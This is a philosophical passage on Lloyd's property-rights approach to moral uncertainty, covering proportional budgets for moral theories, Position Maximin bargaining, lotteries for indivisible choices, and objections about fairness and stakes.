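Lloyd's property-rights approach to moral uncertainty applies the same idea to one person's doubts. We imagine an agent for each moral theory and give each agent a share of the person's resources equal to her credence in its theory. The agents can spend their shares as they like, trade, and sign contracts. The right way for her to act is the combined result of their decisions.

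Lloyd's main example is a banker who plans to give away her earnings. She has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40 per cent in one that favours future generations. The agents have nothing to trade, so she gives 60 per cent to health and 40 per cent to the future. If, on each theory, the favoured cause is five times as good as the other, averaging would send everything to health, because a dollar there is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, against 2.6 for the future.

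Kaczmarek and colleagues call the proportional split intuitive and point out that large donors already do something similar. They cite the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which divided its money among several "worldviews". They acknowledge that proportional splitting can be absurd if the parties' projects interfere with each other. In one of their cases, Jane is torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which it is seriously wrong. If she splits her money between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Spending it all on malaria nets would be better according to both theories, so the two agents should sign a contract to do that.

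Each theory's ranking is enough to show that the contract is an improvement. But when several contracts are better for everyone, the agents need a way to choose between them. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's bargaining solution, which requires interval scales. Lloyd wants a method that also works for theories that only rank outcomes, and tentatively suggests one called Position Maximin. It considers only the efficient agreements that no agent ranks below having no agreement. For each agent, an agreement's score is the fraction of these agreements that the agent ranks no higher than it. The method picks the agreement whose lowest score is highest.

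In Lloyd's example, three agents rank three agreements from best to worst as X, Y, Z; Z, Y, X; and Y, X, Z. X and Z each come last for at least one agent, so their lowest fraction is 1/3. Y never comes lower than second, so it wins with a lowest fraction of 2/3.

When there is a continuum of agreements, we have to decide how to measure fractions of it. Suppose two agents can split $10 million in any proportion. The middle agreement is an even split if we measure agreements in dollars, but if we measure them by the square of the first agent's gain, the middle agreement gives the first agent $7.1 million and the second $2.9 million. This is Shapley's problem again, and Lloyd acknowledges in a footnote that the method assumes a privileged way to measure each resource, such as hours and not hours squared. That seems reasonable for hours and dollars, since people already buy and sell them in those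 units. It is harder to defend for the long-run future, where we could measure what each party gets by distance, volume or energy.

Some choices can't be divided. Lloyd gives each agent a chance of deciding equal to the credence in its theory, and the agents can trade these chances too. If a person has many separate units to distribute and draws lots for each, the result approaches a proportional split. With a single choice, the method can be alarming. In a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, someone with 10 per cent credence that they should push a man in front of a trolley would have a 10 per cent chance of doing it. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their paper also includes an alternative method, which chooses the option with the highest chance.

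### Are equal physical shares fair?

Two parties with equal stakes may value further resources very differently. Suppose the first party's value rises with the square root of its share, while the second's rises in direct proportion. An equal split gives the first party 71 per cent of the value it would get from the whole fund, but the second only 50 per cent. Equalizing these percentages would require giving the first party 38 per cent of the fund and the second 62 per cent. Each would then get 62 per cent of the value it would get from the whole fund.

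Rankings of divisions can't settle which split is fairer, because both parties prefer more money to less. The second split gives more to a party that is harder to satisfy, so each would have a reason to exaggerate its needs. Equal budgets avoid this problem. They also suit parties who own equal stakes in the fund, since ownership doesn't normally depend on how much use someone can make of the money. Both arguments are less persuasive for one person's moral theories, which own nothing and can't exaggerate.

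Trade removes some of the waste. If the first party has no use for more than $10 million, its ranking shows that it is indifferent to any further money, and the rest can go to the second party without making the first worse off. If the first party has even a slight use for the rest, its ranking is the same as that of a party that needs every dollar. A party that needs $60 million to achieve anything would prefer a coin toss for a $100 million fund to a guaranteed $50 million, and a second party that is neutral about risk would not object. The two can find that agreement only if they also rank lotteries.

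A further objection is that the property-rights approach ignores stakes. Lloyd considers a person with equal credence in two theories who shifts her credence in the second to an amplified version, on which every difference in value is 100 times as large. If the theories are comparable, averaging would now follow the second theory much more often. But nothing changes under the property-rights approach, because the amplified theory gets the same budget and ranks everything in the same order. Kaczmarek and colleagues see a benefit in this, since a religion that someone hardly believes can't take over all her giving on the grounds that it would save souls from eternal damnation. Lloyd replies to the objection that differences in value are never comparable between theories. Anyone who accepts even some of these comparisons, as MacAskill and colleagues do, needs another reason to give both versions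 the same share.
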